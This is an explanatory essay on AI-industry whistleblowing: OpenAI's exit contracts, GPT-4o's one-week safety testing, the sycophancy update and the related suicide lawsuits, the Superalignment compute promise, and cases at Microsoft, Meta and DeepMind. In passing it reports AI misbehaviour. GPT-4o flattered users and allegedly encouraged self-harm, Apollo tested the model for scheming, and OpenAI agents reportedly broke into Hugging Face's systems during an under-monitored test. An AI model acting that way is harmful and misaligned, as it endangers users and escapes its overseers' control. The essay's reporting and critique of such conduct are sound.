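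Most important, the terms threatened current employees, whom OpenAI most needed to keep. Nearly everyone leaves a company eventually, so their own equity was at risk. Platformer observed that OpenAI's commercial prospects had made its employees' equity worth millions, and that most of them clearly preferred to work for that kind of company. In November 2023 that financial interest had helped Altman, because the directors' decision to fire him endangered a share sale. Six months later it worked against management, because even a researcher who thought Kokotajlo's fears about AI were absurd had a strong financial reason to want the clause removed.

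OpenAI says it was already fixing the problem. If so, it might well have written milder exit papers for future leavers by the summer even without the leak. But it had spent that spring pressing people to sign, so it was much less likely to write to hundreds of former employees to release them from the terms. The leak was probably the main reason it did so, and CNBC's reporting on share sales probably contributed to the fairer rules that followed.

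## Was GPT-4o's safety testing rushed, and did it matter?

Two months after Vox published OpenAI's exit contracts, unnamed insiders told The Washington Post that the company had rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o, the model it released on May 13, 2024 to power ChatGPT. Unlike in the Vox case, outsiders had no documents to check, but OpenAI confirmed the central fact that the tests took one week.

OpenAI therefore almost certainly rushed the testing. It is much harder to tell whether the rush hurt anyone, as several families have since claimed in court.

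### What OpenAI had to test

The rules came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which the company had published five months before the launch. They dealt only with catastrophic risks, which OpenAI defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill many people. Staff had to rate each new model on four of them:

- cybersecurity, or how much the model helps people attack computer systems
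- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- persuasion, or how well it changes people's beliefs
- autonomy, or whether it can act on its own, for example by acquiring resources or copying itself

Each rating was low, medium, high or critical. For biological threats, a model counted as medium if it gave experts meaningful help in creating a known threat, and as high if it could help anyone with basic training, such as an introductory college biology course, create one.

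OpenAI promised to rate a model before and after adding safeguards, and to release it only if every rating after safeguards was medium or lower. It also promised to test versions specially trained for misuse, since a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is.

The Preparedness team ran the tests and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members came from across the company. The group advised OpenAI's leaders, who made the final decision, though the board could reverse it. Leaders could also decide without the group, so the group could not delay a launch by taking its time.

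The framework set no minimum testing time. Its rules were also looser than the Post suggested when it wrote that the framework called for biologists with doctorates and outside auditors if the risks were high enough. The biologists appear only in a sample scorecard that OpenAI labelled illustrative, and the advisory group could choose how often auditors checked the results. OpenAI could complete its tests in a week without breaking any specific rule, so the employees' complaint must be about how well it did the work.

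### One week

The Post published its story on July 12, 2024. Three people familiar with the matter said safety team members had felt pressure to speed through the new tests to meet a launch date chosen by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the Post that the company "didn't cut corners" on its safety process, though she recognised that the launch had been stressful. An anonymous representative of OpenAI's Preparedness team told the paper that a week had been enough to complete the tests but that the timing was "squeezed". He called it "just not the best way to do it" and said the team was rethinking its approach.

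Both answers could be true, because the team may have finished every test on its list and still had too little time to think about the results. The representative said the Safety Advisory Group had been warned that its time for analysis would be limited. That is worrying because the group's job was to notice what the testers had missed.

He also described preparations that make the week sound less reckless. The team did practice runs beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had agreed with Mira Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

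OpenAI had a fallback plan and expected to launch one version or the other on the chosen date, so the party invitation doesn't prove that its leaders meant to ignore the tests. But the plan could help only if the testers found a problem and recognised it in time.

Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass. According to the Post, they were dismayed that OpenAI treated its new rules as an afterthought the first time it had a big chance to apply them. William Saunders, who had left in February, said on a podcast that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates. Jan Leike made a broader complaint about the company's priorities when he resigned days after the launch.

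GPT-4o's testing went beyond the week that the employees described. OpenAI later reported that more than 100 outside testers had tried to make the model misbehave between early March and late June 2024. They concentrated on its new voice features, and did part of their work after the public had the text version. OpenAI also said it had run its catastrophic-risk tests throughout development, with "a final sweep" before launch. The employees were probably describing that final sweep, which was still important because it covered the version OpenAI was about to release.

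### The scores

At launch, OpenAI announced only that GPT-4o did not score above medium in any category. It published the details twelve weeks later, on August 8, in its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024).

| Risk | Rating | What OpenAI did and found |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | It set 172 tasks from hacking competitions. With ten attempts at each, the model solved 19% of the high-school tasks, none at college level and 1% at professional level |
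| Biological threats | Low | It randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions using the internet, GPT-4o or a version trained not to refuse |
| Persuasion | Medium, narrowly | The model's political articles and chats were not more persuasive than professional writing overall, but did better in 3 of 12 comparisons |
| Autonomy | Low | In 100 trials, the model never completed the full task of copying itself and acquiring resources, though it managed some of the steps |

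The highest of the four ratings sets the overall one, so GPT-4o was a medium-risk model and OpenAI could release it.

These results suggest that the rush did not lead to the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. To rate high for cybersecurity, a model had to find and exploit valuable flaws in well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a whole attack from a detailed plan. GPT-4o solved none of the college-level puzzles. To rate high for persuasion, it would have had to be as persuasive as someone able to sway a whole country. A few more weeks of testing might have changed a borderline score, but probably not enough to raise it to high.

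The system card leaves some gaps, though. For the category that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, OpenAI reported only biological tests. It also combined results from before and after the launch, so readers can't tell from the card exactly what the company's leaders knew on May 13. For example, in one study of the model's voice, researchers surveyed more than 3,800 people and asked for their opinions again a week later. That could hardly have fitted into the week in question, though it didn't need to, because OpenAI held the voice features back.

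Two independent groups, METR and Apollo Research, tested GPT-4o's ability to act on its own only after OpenAI had released the text version, so their findings came too late to inform the decision to launch. Apollo thought the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, meaning secretly working against the people in charge of it.

In September 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had worked 20-hour days and lacked time to double-check their work, according to people familiar with the project. After the launch, a second analysis found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. Some employees thought the company could have fixed the problem before the release if it had taken longer.

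OpenAI had already published a less alarming result in the system card, which said the text version had "marginally" crossed from low into medium. The Journal's sources and the card may well describe the same finding, because a model that moves from low to medium has exceeded a threshold but can still be released under OpenAI's rules. If the second analysis had rated GPT-4o high, OpenAI would have been breaking those rules by keeping it on sale without further safeguards. The analysis is not public, so outsiders cannot rule out a high rating, but the card makes it unlikely.

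### The update that flattered people

OpenAI's clearest failure in testing GPT-4o involved an update released on April 25, 2025, almost a year after the original version launched. After the update, ChatGPT began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas, behaviour that AI researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later.

Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities before he left, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the chatbot had encouraged grand delusions and self-harm. After wondering whether such behaviour was too hard to catch, he concluded that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests" and definitely should have tested for sycophancy.

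OpenAI largely agreed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's admission that it had no "specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy", although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Adler told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, already had an entire section against sycophancy.

Time doesn't seem to have been the main problem. In its post-mortem, OpenAI said that experts try out each new model before launch, in what staff call "vibe checks", to catch things that automated tests miss. Some had reported that the new version felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who tried it liked it. "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call," the company wrote, in a passage that ISPR's *Perils of presence* reproduces.

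The preference for what users liked went back to GPT-4o's training. ChatGPT asked people to choose between pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. According to *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article that a blogger excerpted, this made GPT-4o very popular, although early versions trained heavily this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. Some staff warned against relying on the method too much, but engineers kept using it for later updates. People tend to like being agreed with, so training on their choices could plausibly teach a model to flatter them.

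The commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* pointed out that OpenAI had not specifically committed to not overruling its expert testers again, and proposed giving them a veto. A full veto may be too much, because testers' hunches can be wrong, but OpenAI could at least have found out why the model felt off to them before releasing it to everyone.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it claimed "significant advances" in minimising sycophancy. That is the company's own assessment, but it was at least measuring sycophancy by then.

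### The lawsuits

On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in a San Francisco court. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, became his closest confidant and encouraged his suicidal thoughts instead of steering him to people who could help.

The Raines allege that OpenAI brought GPT-4o's launch forward to beat a Google event and squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week. This is part of their explanation of how such a product reached their son. Seven more lawsuits followed in California that November, four of them over suicides, and the lawyers repeated the allegation that testing was squeezed into one week.

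OpenAI denies that it caused Adam Raine's death. In its November 2025 response to the suit, it argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had violated its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that his troubles began before he used ChatGPT.

The Post reported that the tests took a week. The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI had planned to spend months on them, which the Post did not report. Internal schedules could settle the point, and although OpenAI never had to give them to a reporter, it may have to hand them over in a lawsuit.

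The sycophantic update cannot explain Adam Raine's death either, because he died on April 11, two weeks before OpenAI released it. But the company's staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before then, so his parents can still argue that earlier versions had a milder form of the same fault.

### Would a longer test have caught it?

To connect the rushed week with the deaths, the plaintiffs need to show that a longer test would have found the problem. This is the weakest part of the argument, because OpenAI was testing for weapons, hacking, persuasion and autonomy, none of which is the same as a lonely person's growing dependence on a chatbot.

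More time helps testers find rare failures of a kind they are already looking for. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one in 1,000 conversations about a certain subject. Testers who hold 500 such conversations have a 39% chance of seeing the failure at least once (1 − 0.999^500), and testers who have time for 2,000 have an 86% chance. But if they never test that subject, they won't find the failure, no matter how long they test others.

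OpenAI's persuasion tests came closest to testing whether someone in distress would come to trust the model over their own family after months of daily use. But they only measured whether an article, audio clip or conversation changed people's political opinions.

OpenAI did test GPT-4o separately for self-harm. In the system card, the text version got a perfect score for not giving instructions, but that is little evidence of how the model would behave in a relationship that develops over months. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. Testers would have needed to simulate long conversations with a vulnerable user to find the alleged fault before launch, so another week of biology questions would not have revealed it.

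A better argument for the plaintiffs is that OpenAI promised in the framework to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", risks outside its four categories, and a team struggling to finish its existing tests has no time to do that. OpenAI designed the framework for catastrophes, but it defined them to include severe harm to "many individuals", which a product with hundreds of millions of users could cause through many separate cases.

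OpenAI had also noticed the risk. Its system card described testers using language that suggested they were forming a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." OpenAI said the instances seemed benign but needed further study, particularly over longer periods. It put this passage in a discussion of effects on society, where the model got no rating and no result could have stopped a release.

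OpenAI published that warning in August 2024, and Adam Raine's parents say he started using ChatGPT the following month. The company had time after the launch to do the work it had skipped in May, and it kept updating the model throughout. If it was careless about emotional dependence, its failure to follow up on its own warning over those months looks like a bigger mistake than what it did in the week before launch.

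The tools for such work existed by 2025 at the latest. That year, Anthropic used one of its own models to hold thousands of long, simulated conversations with OpenAI's models. It found that GPT-4o did worse than Anthropic's best public models on many measures, including how readily it cooperated with people trying to misuse it. Anthropic is a competitor, and it tested a later version than the one released in May 2024. Its results show that longer tests can find faults, but not that OpenAI could have run the same tests a year earlier.

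So the hurried tests probably did not directly cause the deaths. They are better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders put first. That could matter to a jury deciding whether the company was careless, even if jurors don't believe a second week of testing would have saved anyone.

### What the senators got

A White House spokeswoman responded mildly to the Post's story, saying President Biden expected companies to meet their voluntary commitments. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch* (2024) noted that only the companies could ensure that they did. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the Post that outsiders had "no meaningful assurances" that AI companies followed their internal policies.

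Ten days after the story, on July 22, 2024, five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii wrote to Altman. They asked whether OpenAI would honour its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety, whether it would stop using non-disparagement agreements, and whether it would let government agencies test its next major model before release.

Jason Kwon replied for OpenAI at the end of the month. He said the company stood by the 20%, but that the promise had always covered safety work across the company rather than one team. This reading was convenient for OpenAI, which had announced the figure together with the Superalignment team and had since disbanded that team. The day after Kwon's reply, Altman posted that OpenAI was working with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, to give it early access to the next model. The two signed an agreement in August.

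Early access was the most useful result, because it let someone outside OpenAI examine a model before customers used it. The senators don't deserve all the credit, since Anthropic signed a similar agreement at the same time and the Post's story wasn't about Anthropic. The agreement also didn't give the government any power to stop a launch.

OpenAI's promise to do better is even harder to credit to the disclosure. Held told the Post that the company had committed to allocating more time in future, but the Preparedness representative said the team had already reached the same view after the launch: "Let's not do it again." The article did make the commitment public, so outsiders could hold the company to it.

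### New rules

OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Under the new version, the company's leaders still decide whether to accept the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI said it needed the update partly because safeguarding stronger models would take more planning.

Fortune (2025) reported that some people praised the revision for its clearer categories and its attention to newer threats, such as models that copy themselves or get around safeguards. Adler objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of *fine-tuned* models, meaning models given extra training for a particular purpose. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote. He was still happy overall to see the update, and noted that nobody had strictly required OpenAI to write one.

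OpenAI also gave itself room to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without similar safeguards. That clause could easily be used to justify another rush, although the company said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and would announce the decision publicly.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks. It had been the only category in which GPT-4o reached medium. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons* reported that o1, OpenAI's next major model, had also reached medium for persuasion. Ten days after dropping the category, OpenAI released the update that flattered people. Keeping the category would probably have made no difference, terrible as the timing looks, because the old tests were about political opinions. One can also reasonably argue that persuasion is hard to measure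 in a laboratory and easier to police once people are using a model, but that approach makes the users test subjects.

OpenAI also got to judge which releases the rules covered. That same month it released GPT-4.1, a model for software developers, without a system card. A company spokesperson pointed CyberScoop to passages in the new framework, which applies to releases with "a plausible chance" of reaching a new danger threshold. That standard sensibly avoids wasting effort on minor updates, but the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was also a minor update by that standard, and it did more visible harm than many major releases.

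OpenAI's testing rules are no longer purely voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* ties the company's risk assessments to the European Union's AI Act and to a California law on frontier AI. The California law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that ignored its own tests could now face a penalty, which it could not in May 2024, but one that rushed them might still comply.

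### Did OpenAI keep rushing?

If later reports are right, the extra time OpenAI gave its testers did not last. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the company's testing, reported that staff and outside groups now got days for work that had once taken months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a new reasoning model. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing.

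OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. That could be true. Automated tests can do in an afternoon what once took a team a month, so the number of days spent testing is a crude measure of how good the testing was. But automation doesn't help much with the discoveries the GPT-4 tester described, which came from people getting to know a model and trying things nobody had thought of.

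OpenAI released o3 on April 16, the day after it published the new framework, and assessed the model under the new rules, according to its *o3 and o4-mini System Card*. So its safety staff had to learn revised rules while finishing the tests for a launch, much as they had with GPT-4o.

The most troubling later report concerns a test in the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a letter to Altman on October 29, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. According to the letter, the executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*).

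The lawmakers also complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter from Casar, on August 31. The omission doesn't prove that the account is right, but if the account is wrong, OpenAI could easily have used the reply to say so.

The link between haste and harm is much closer here than it was with GPT-4o. The two employees reportedly identified poor monitoring during tests as a weakness, and the break-in then happened during a test. OpenAI has supplied some evidence that better monitoring would have helped. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, it said that when it replayed the events, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead.

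Detecting an attack is easier in a replay than live, because engineers who know how the attack unfolded can build a monitor that recognises it. They also know that the alarm is genuine, whereas a live monitor may raise dozens of false ones. Even so, 30 hours is a long time, and somebody could probably have stopped the agents with much less time.

These two employees told their bosses and not the press, so the public heard about the warning only after the event. De George asks employees to start by telling their bosses, but that doesn't seem to have worked here.

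### Were the Post's sources right to talk?

The people who told the Washington Post in 2024 that the testing was rushed have a decent case, though they had less evidence to share than the former employees who gave Vox OpenAI's exit agreements.

The matter was serious, but less so than some headlines suggested. The sources described a company that treated its main protection against catastrophe as a formality while the White House was relying on such companies to police themselves. They did not describe a broken law or a model that had failed a test. If OpenAI got used to rushing the tests for fairly harmless models, it might well rush them for dangerous ones too.

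Three people gave the Post good evidence about the timing of the tests but little about the consequences. An OpenAI representative confirmed that the tests took a week and that this was uncomfortably short. Their anonymity is therefore much less of a problem, because readers don't have to take their word for the main point. The claim that OpenAI "failed at the process" is one person's judgment, and the Preparedness team's representative, who presumably knew the process at least as well, did not share it.

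It is unclear whether the three sources had first complained inside the company. The Post wrote that the testers compressed the work despite complaints from employees, so somebody had objected at the time. By July the model was already out, and another complaint could only have affected the next launch. The Preparedness team was already rethinking its methods, so going to a newspaper was less necessary than if nobody had been listening. But the sources may not have known that, and nobody outside OpenAI did.

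The sources revealed very little that could do damage. A testing schedule and a party invitation are embarrassing, but they don't help anyone build a weapon or copy a model. A detailed description of the biological tests could have done real harm, but the article didn't include one.

The three sources could also expect speaking to the Post to do some good, since Congress and the White House were deciding how far to trust the companies' promises. They were justified in speaking, given what they knew, and OpenAI's own admission supported their account of the rush. They did not claim that the rush had hurt anyone. The plaintiffs' lawyers made that claim a year later, and the sources shouldn't be held responsible if it turns out to be false.

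## What did other insiders disclose, and what came of it?

OpenAI dropped its exit terms within a week of their publication, but employees' accounts of GPT-4o's rushed tests led to little more than a promise of extra time. Insiders at OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Google made other disclosures in the same two years, with equally varied results.

### Jan Leike and the 20% promise

Leike led the Superalignment team with Sutskever until both resigned in May 2024. In his posts about leaving, he wrote, without giving figures, that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (the computing power it needed for experiments).

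Four days later, Kahn (2024) gave more details in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. About six people familiar with the team told him it had never received anything close to the 20% that OpenAI promised in July 2023. The team got its chips through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. It could ask for more between budgets, but its superiors routinely refused. The sources said that Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Murati was among those who decided on them. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

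Five sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working at the company and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. If so, the team may have suffered because of Sutskever's vote against Altman. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start, which would mean OpenAI never budgeted for its promise.

Whether OpenAI broke the promise depends on its wording. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) opens by announcing the new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Most readers would conclude that the team would get that compute. Further down, OpenAI says it will spread the 20% "over the next four years" and expects many teams to contribute. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether this meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or almost nothing for three years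 and most of it in the fourth.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It then had to provide 20 units by July 2027, and a team that received one unit in the first year could not prove that the company was behind schedule. The promised amount also didn't increase as OpenAI acquired more computing power, so if the company had 800 units by 2027, those 20 would be 2.5% of its supply.

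The five senators who wrote to Altman in July 2024 also asked for the actual percentage if the company did not plan to honour the promise (Office of Senator Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that the 20% was for safety work across the company "over multiple years", in the words of BNN Bloomberg (2024). That fits the later part of the announcement, but the announcement had set the computing power aside for controlling AI much smarter than people. "Safety" also covers everyday work such as stopping ChatGPT from giving out recipes for explosives, so OpenAI could keep the promise as it now describes it without doing much of the research it originally announced.

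Altman and Brockman thanked Leike publicly and said OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They wanted to focus on testing the models under development and do less theoretical work on future ones. That is a reasonable approach to the research, but OpenAI could have told the team about it before refusing its requests for chips.

After Leike resigned, OpenAI did not give the team its computing power. It disbanded the team and moved the remaining 25 or so people elsewhere. Goldman (2024) reported that Leike had ended his posts by telling colleagues he was counting on them to change the company's culture. Many of them left too, and Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had gone by August 2024.

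Leike soon joined Anthropic, so he had an interest in how people compared the two companies. Still, several people with no public stake in his reputation confirmed that the team was short of computing power.

### William Saunders before the Senate

Saunders, who had worked on Leike's team, testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 17, 2024. The other witnesses included Toner and Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher (Hendrix, 2024, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*).

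Saunders's most serious factual claim, in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), was that there had been long periods when he "or hundreds of other engineers" could have bypassed access controls and stolen OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Aschenbrenner had warned mainly about foreign governments, whereas Saunders described a theft that a disgruntled colleague could have carried out. It would also have exposed the models themselves, which are more valuable than messages on a staff forum.

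He did not say when the weaknesses existed or how they worked. He was right to leave out the technical details, which might have helped a thief, but outsiders cannot check his account without them. The later reports of loose access to OpenAI's code make it more believable but do not confirm it.

Saunders also told the senators that OpenAI's new o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which OpenAI had already said when it released the model. He thought AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years, by September 2027. He had spent years in high school training for an international computer science competition, and o1 had just gone from failing to qualify for it to winning a gold medal. That result is a good reason to be impressed, but the three-year timeline is a forecast, and his years inside OpenAI give it only a little extra weight.

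He asked Congress for independent testing before and after release, an independent oversight body, a clear point of contact for insiders, and legal protection for those who used it. He also predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving. The day before the hearing, OpenAI had announced that Altman was leaving its safety committee. Two years later, Congress has not created the oversight body.

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, left five weeks after the hearing and was much gentler in his criticism. According to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024), he wrote that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish, and that neither it nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree. The company disbanded his team, wished him well and offered him funding, computing credits and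 early access to its models. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to. His hesitation was sensible, since a researcher who needs a company's models for his work has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### Suchir Balaji and copyright

Suchir Balaji spent nearly four years at OpenAI, where he helped gather the internet data the company used to train its models. He left in August 2024. On October 23 he told *The New York Times* that OpenAI had broken copyright law, and he published an essay explaining his reasoning.

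In American law, *fair use* allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors:

1. the purpose of the use, including whether it turns the work into something new
2. the nature of the original work
3. how much the user copied
4. the effect on the market for the original

Balaji argued that none of the four favoured ChatGPT. He focused mainly on the fourth, pointing out that traffic to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had fallen after ChatGPT appeared. He thought people were asking the chatbot instead. He also tried to show mathematically how a model's output depends on its training data.

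His claims were more careful than some of the headlines about him. He wrote at the start of the essay that "no broad statement can be made" about generative AI because judges decide fair use case by case. Remmelt (2024) reproduces this opening in *Ex-OpenAI researcher says OpenAI mass-violated copyright law*.

OpenAI replied that it trained on publicly available data and that long-standing precedents protected it. Meyer pointed out that Balaji was a computer scientist and that plenty of copyright lawyers thought the fair use defence should succeed. Ed Newton-Rex, head of audio at the image and music developer Stability AI, had made the same argument before Balaji, resigning over the issue in November 2023.

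Courts have since reached mixed conclusions.

| Case | Decision | What it means for Balaji's claim |
|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use | Against him |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use | Against him, with room left for evidence of market harm |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI*, Munich, November 2025 | OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics | For him, but under German law |
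| *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, September 2026 | Training a legal search engine on a rival's summaries was not fair use | Partly for him; the product did not generate text |
| *The New York Times v. OpenAI* | No ruling on fair use by early November 2026 | The most direct test |

The two American rulings closest to Balaji's subject, both from June 2025, went against his conclusion. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, the models in those cases did not substantially reproduce their training material. Baker Botts (2026) cautions that the rulings don't excuse a company that obtained its data unlawfully, or rule out claims of market harm. IPWatchdog's *Copyright and AI Collide* (2025) adds that neither ruling binds other courts.

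According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026), the Munich court inferred from the chatbot's answers that the models contained the lyrics. Balaji's argument did not depend on this, since he accepted that models rarely produce close copies and objected to the copying that happens during training.

The ROSS ruling was the first by a federal appeals court on AI training. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* explains that three of the four fair use factors went against ROSS. The exception was the nature of the work, which Balaji had considered the least important. The judges counted harm to the market for licensing training data, a point that publishers suing OpenAI also make. But the judges distinguished ROSS's search engine from systems that write new text. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* notes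 that the ruling therefore leaves open whether training those systems is fair use.

The *Times* lawsuit may answer that question. The Trump administration called AI training "extraordinarily" transformative in a brief filed on September 1, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US government backs OpenAI in New York Times copyright case*. The brief is only advisory, and the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on November 2, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

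Documents from that lawsuit have strengthened the factual side of Balaji's argument, that chatbots compete with the sites they learn from. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* quotes Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, who wrote that its products "are largely substitutive, period" and would become more so. Microsoft's own figures showed that readers clicked through to the *Times* and the *Daily News* 83% to 93% less often from its chatbot than from its search engine. Lawyers disagree about how much the documents will matter in court.

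So Balaji was probably right that ChatGPT takes readers from some of its sources, but whether that makes the training illegal is undecided. In November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers named him as someone who might have relevant documents, and later that month he was found dead at home, aged 26. Fortune (2024) reported that San Francisco's medical examiner determined that he had died by suicide and that police found no evidence of foul play. OpenAI said it was devastated. His mother has questioned the official finding, according to *An OpenAI whistleblower was found dead in his apartment* (Garfinkle and Schwartz, 2025).

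### Microsoft, Meta and Google

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time. He found that harmless requests could produce disturbing pictures. The words "car accident", for example, could bring up sexualised women beside wrecked cars. He reported this to Microsoft in December 2023, and the company referred him to OpenAI, whose DALL-E 3 model the product used. When he posted an open letter about the problem on LinkedIn, Microsoft's lawyers told him to take it down.

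On March 6, 2024, Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to the US Federal Trade Commission. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, or at least to add warnings and rate the app for adults. Microsoft told CNBC that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had proper channels for them. Within days it blocked several of the prompts he had publicised, but it did not do what he had asked. CNBC found that the prompt "car accident" still produced violent images.

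Jones followed De George's order of steps more closely than most, because he spent several months raising his concerns with his employer before going elsewhere. His evidence was also unusually good, because a reporter could enter the same prompts and see the results.

On August 14, 2025, Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rulebook for its chatbots, which was more than 200 pages long. The rules allowed a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved them. Reuters did not say how it obtained the rulebook, though the source was probably an insider.

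Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called those passages erroneous and said it had deleted them after Reuters asked about them. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation the next day. Two weeks later, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or have romantic conversations with teenagers. But it had left in place other passages that Reuters had questioned, including one that let the chatbots write arguments demeaning people because of their race, and it wouldn't share the revised rulebook.

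The best-documented case at Google DeepMind concerned military work. Time reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 employees, about 5% of the laboratory, had signed an internal letter that May asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations and create a new body to prevent military use of DeepMind's technology. The letter had far more support than any other disclosure covered here. Google said that it followed its published AI principles and that its cloud contract with the Israeli government was not aimed at sensitive military work. Four signers told Time they had received no meaningful response. In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons from its AI principles.

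### What went with a quick result?

| Case | Evidence | Who spoke | Cost of what they wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal | Directors' word at first | Named | High | Reversed in five days |
| Aschenbrenner's security warning | A memo, still unpublished | Named | High | Gradual tightening, mostly for other reasons |
| OpenAI's exit terms | Contracts | Mostly anonymous | Low | Dropped within a week |
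| GPT-4o's tests | Recollection, partly confirmed by OpenAI | Anonymous | Fairly high | A promise of more time |
| The 20% promise | Recollection | Leike named, others anonymous | High | Team disbanded |
| Saunders's testimony | Recollection | Named | High | No new oversight body |
| Balaji's claim | Argument from mostly public facts | Named | Very high | Undecided in court |
| Jones's warnings | Images anyone could reproduce | Named | Low for warnings and blocked prompts | Some prompts blocked within days |
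| Meta's chatbot rules | Internal rulebook | Anonymous | Low | Some passages deleted at once |
| DeepMind letter | The letter itself | Signers unnamed | High | None |

Disclosures got quick results when outsiders could check the evidence. Microsoft and Meta could not deny what a reporter had on screen, and OpenAI could not deny its own contracts. Recollections are easier to dispute, and they vary even when everyone is honest. Meyer wrote that staff had nine days to test GPT-4o, but the Post's sources remembered one week. The difference hardly matters here, but a company can use small discrepancies to cast doubt on a whole account.

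Leike, Saunders and Balaji all spoke under their own names, and little changed as a result, while anonymous sources were behind two of the three quick changes. This may be because people who give their names tend to stick to opinions, which are safer to share. Someone who hands over a contract is breaking a promise and has good reason to stay anonymous. When there are no documents, a name still helps readers judge an account. They could consider Saunders's job and his time at the company, but could not do the same for Kahn's sources.

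A specific demand helps, because a company can more easily show that it has added a warning label than that it has become more responsible. But being specific is not enough, as the DeepMind letter and the 20% figure show.

How much a remedy requires of the company seems to matter most. In all three of the quick changes, the company could act in a few days without giving up revenue, computing power or a launch date. Where the remedy required more, the company kept its course, changed slowly or offered a promise. Even Microsoft and Meta stopped after making the easy changes.

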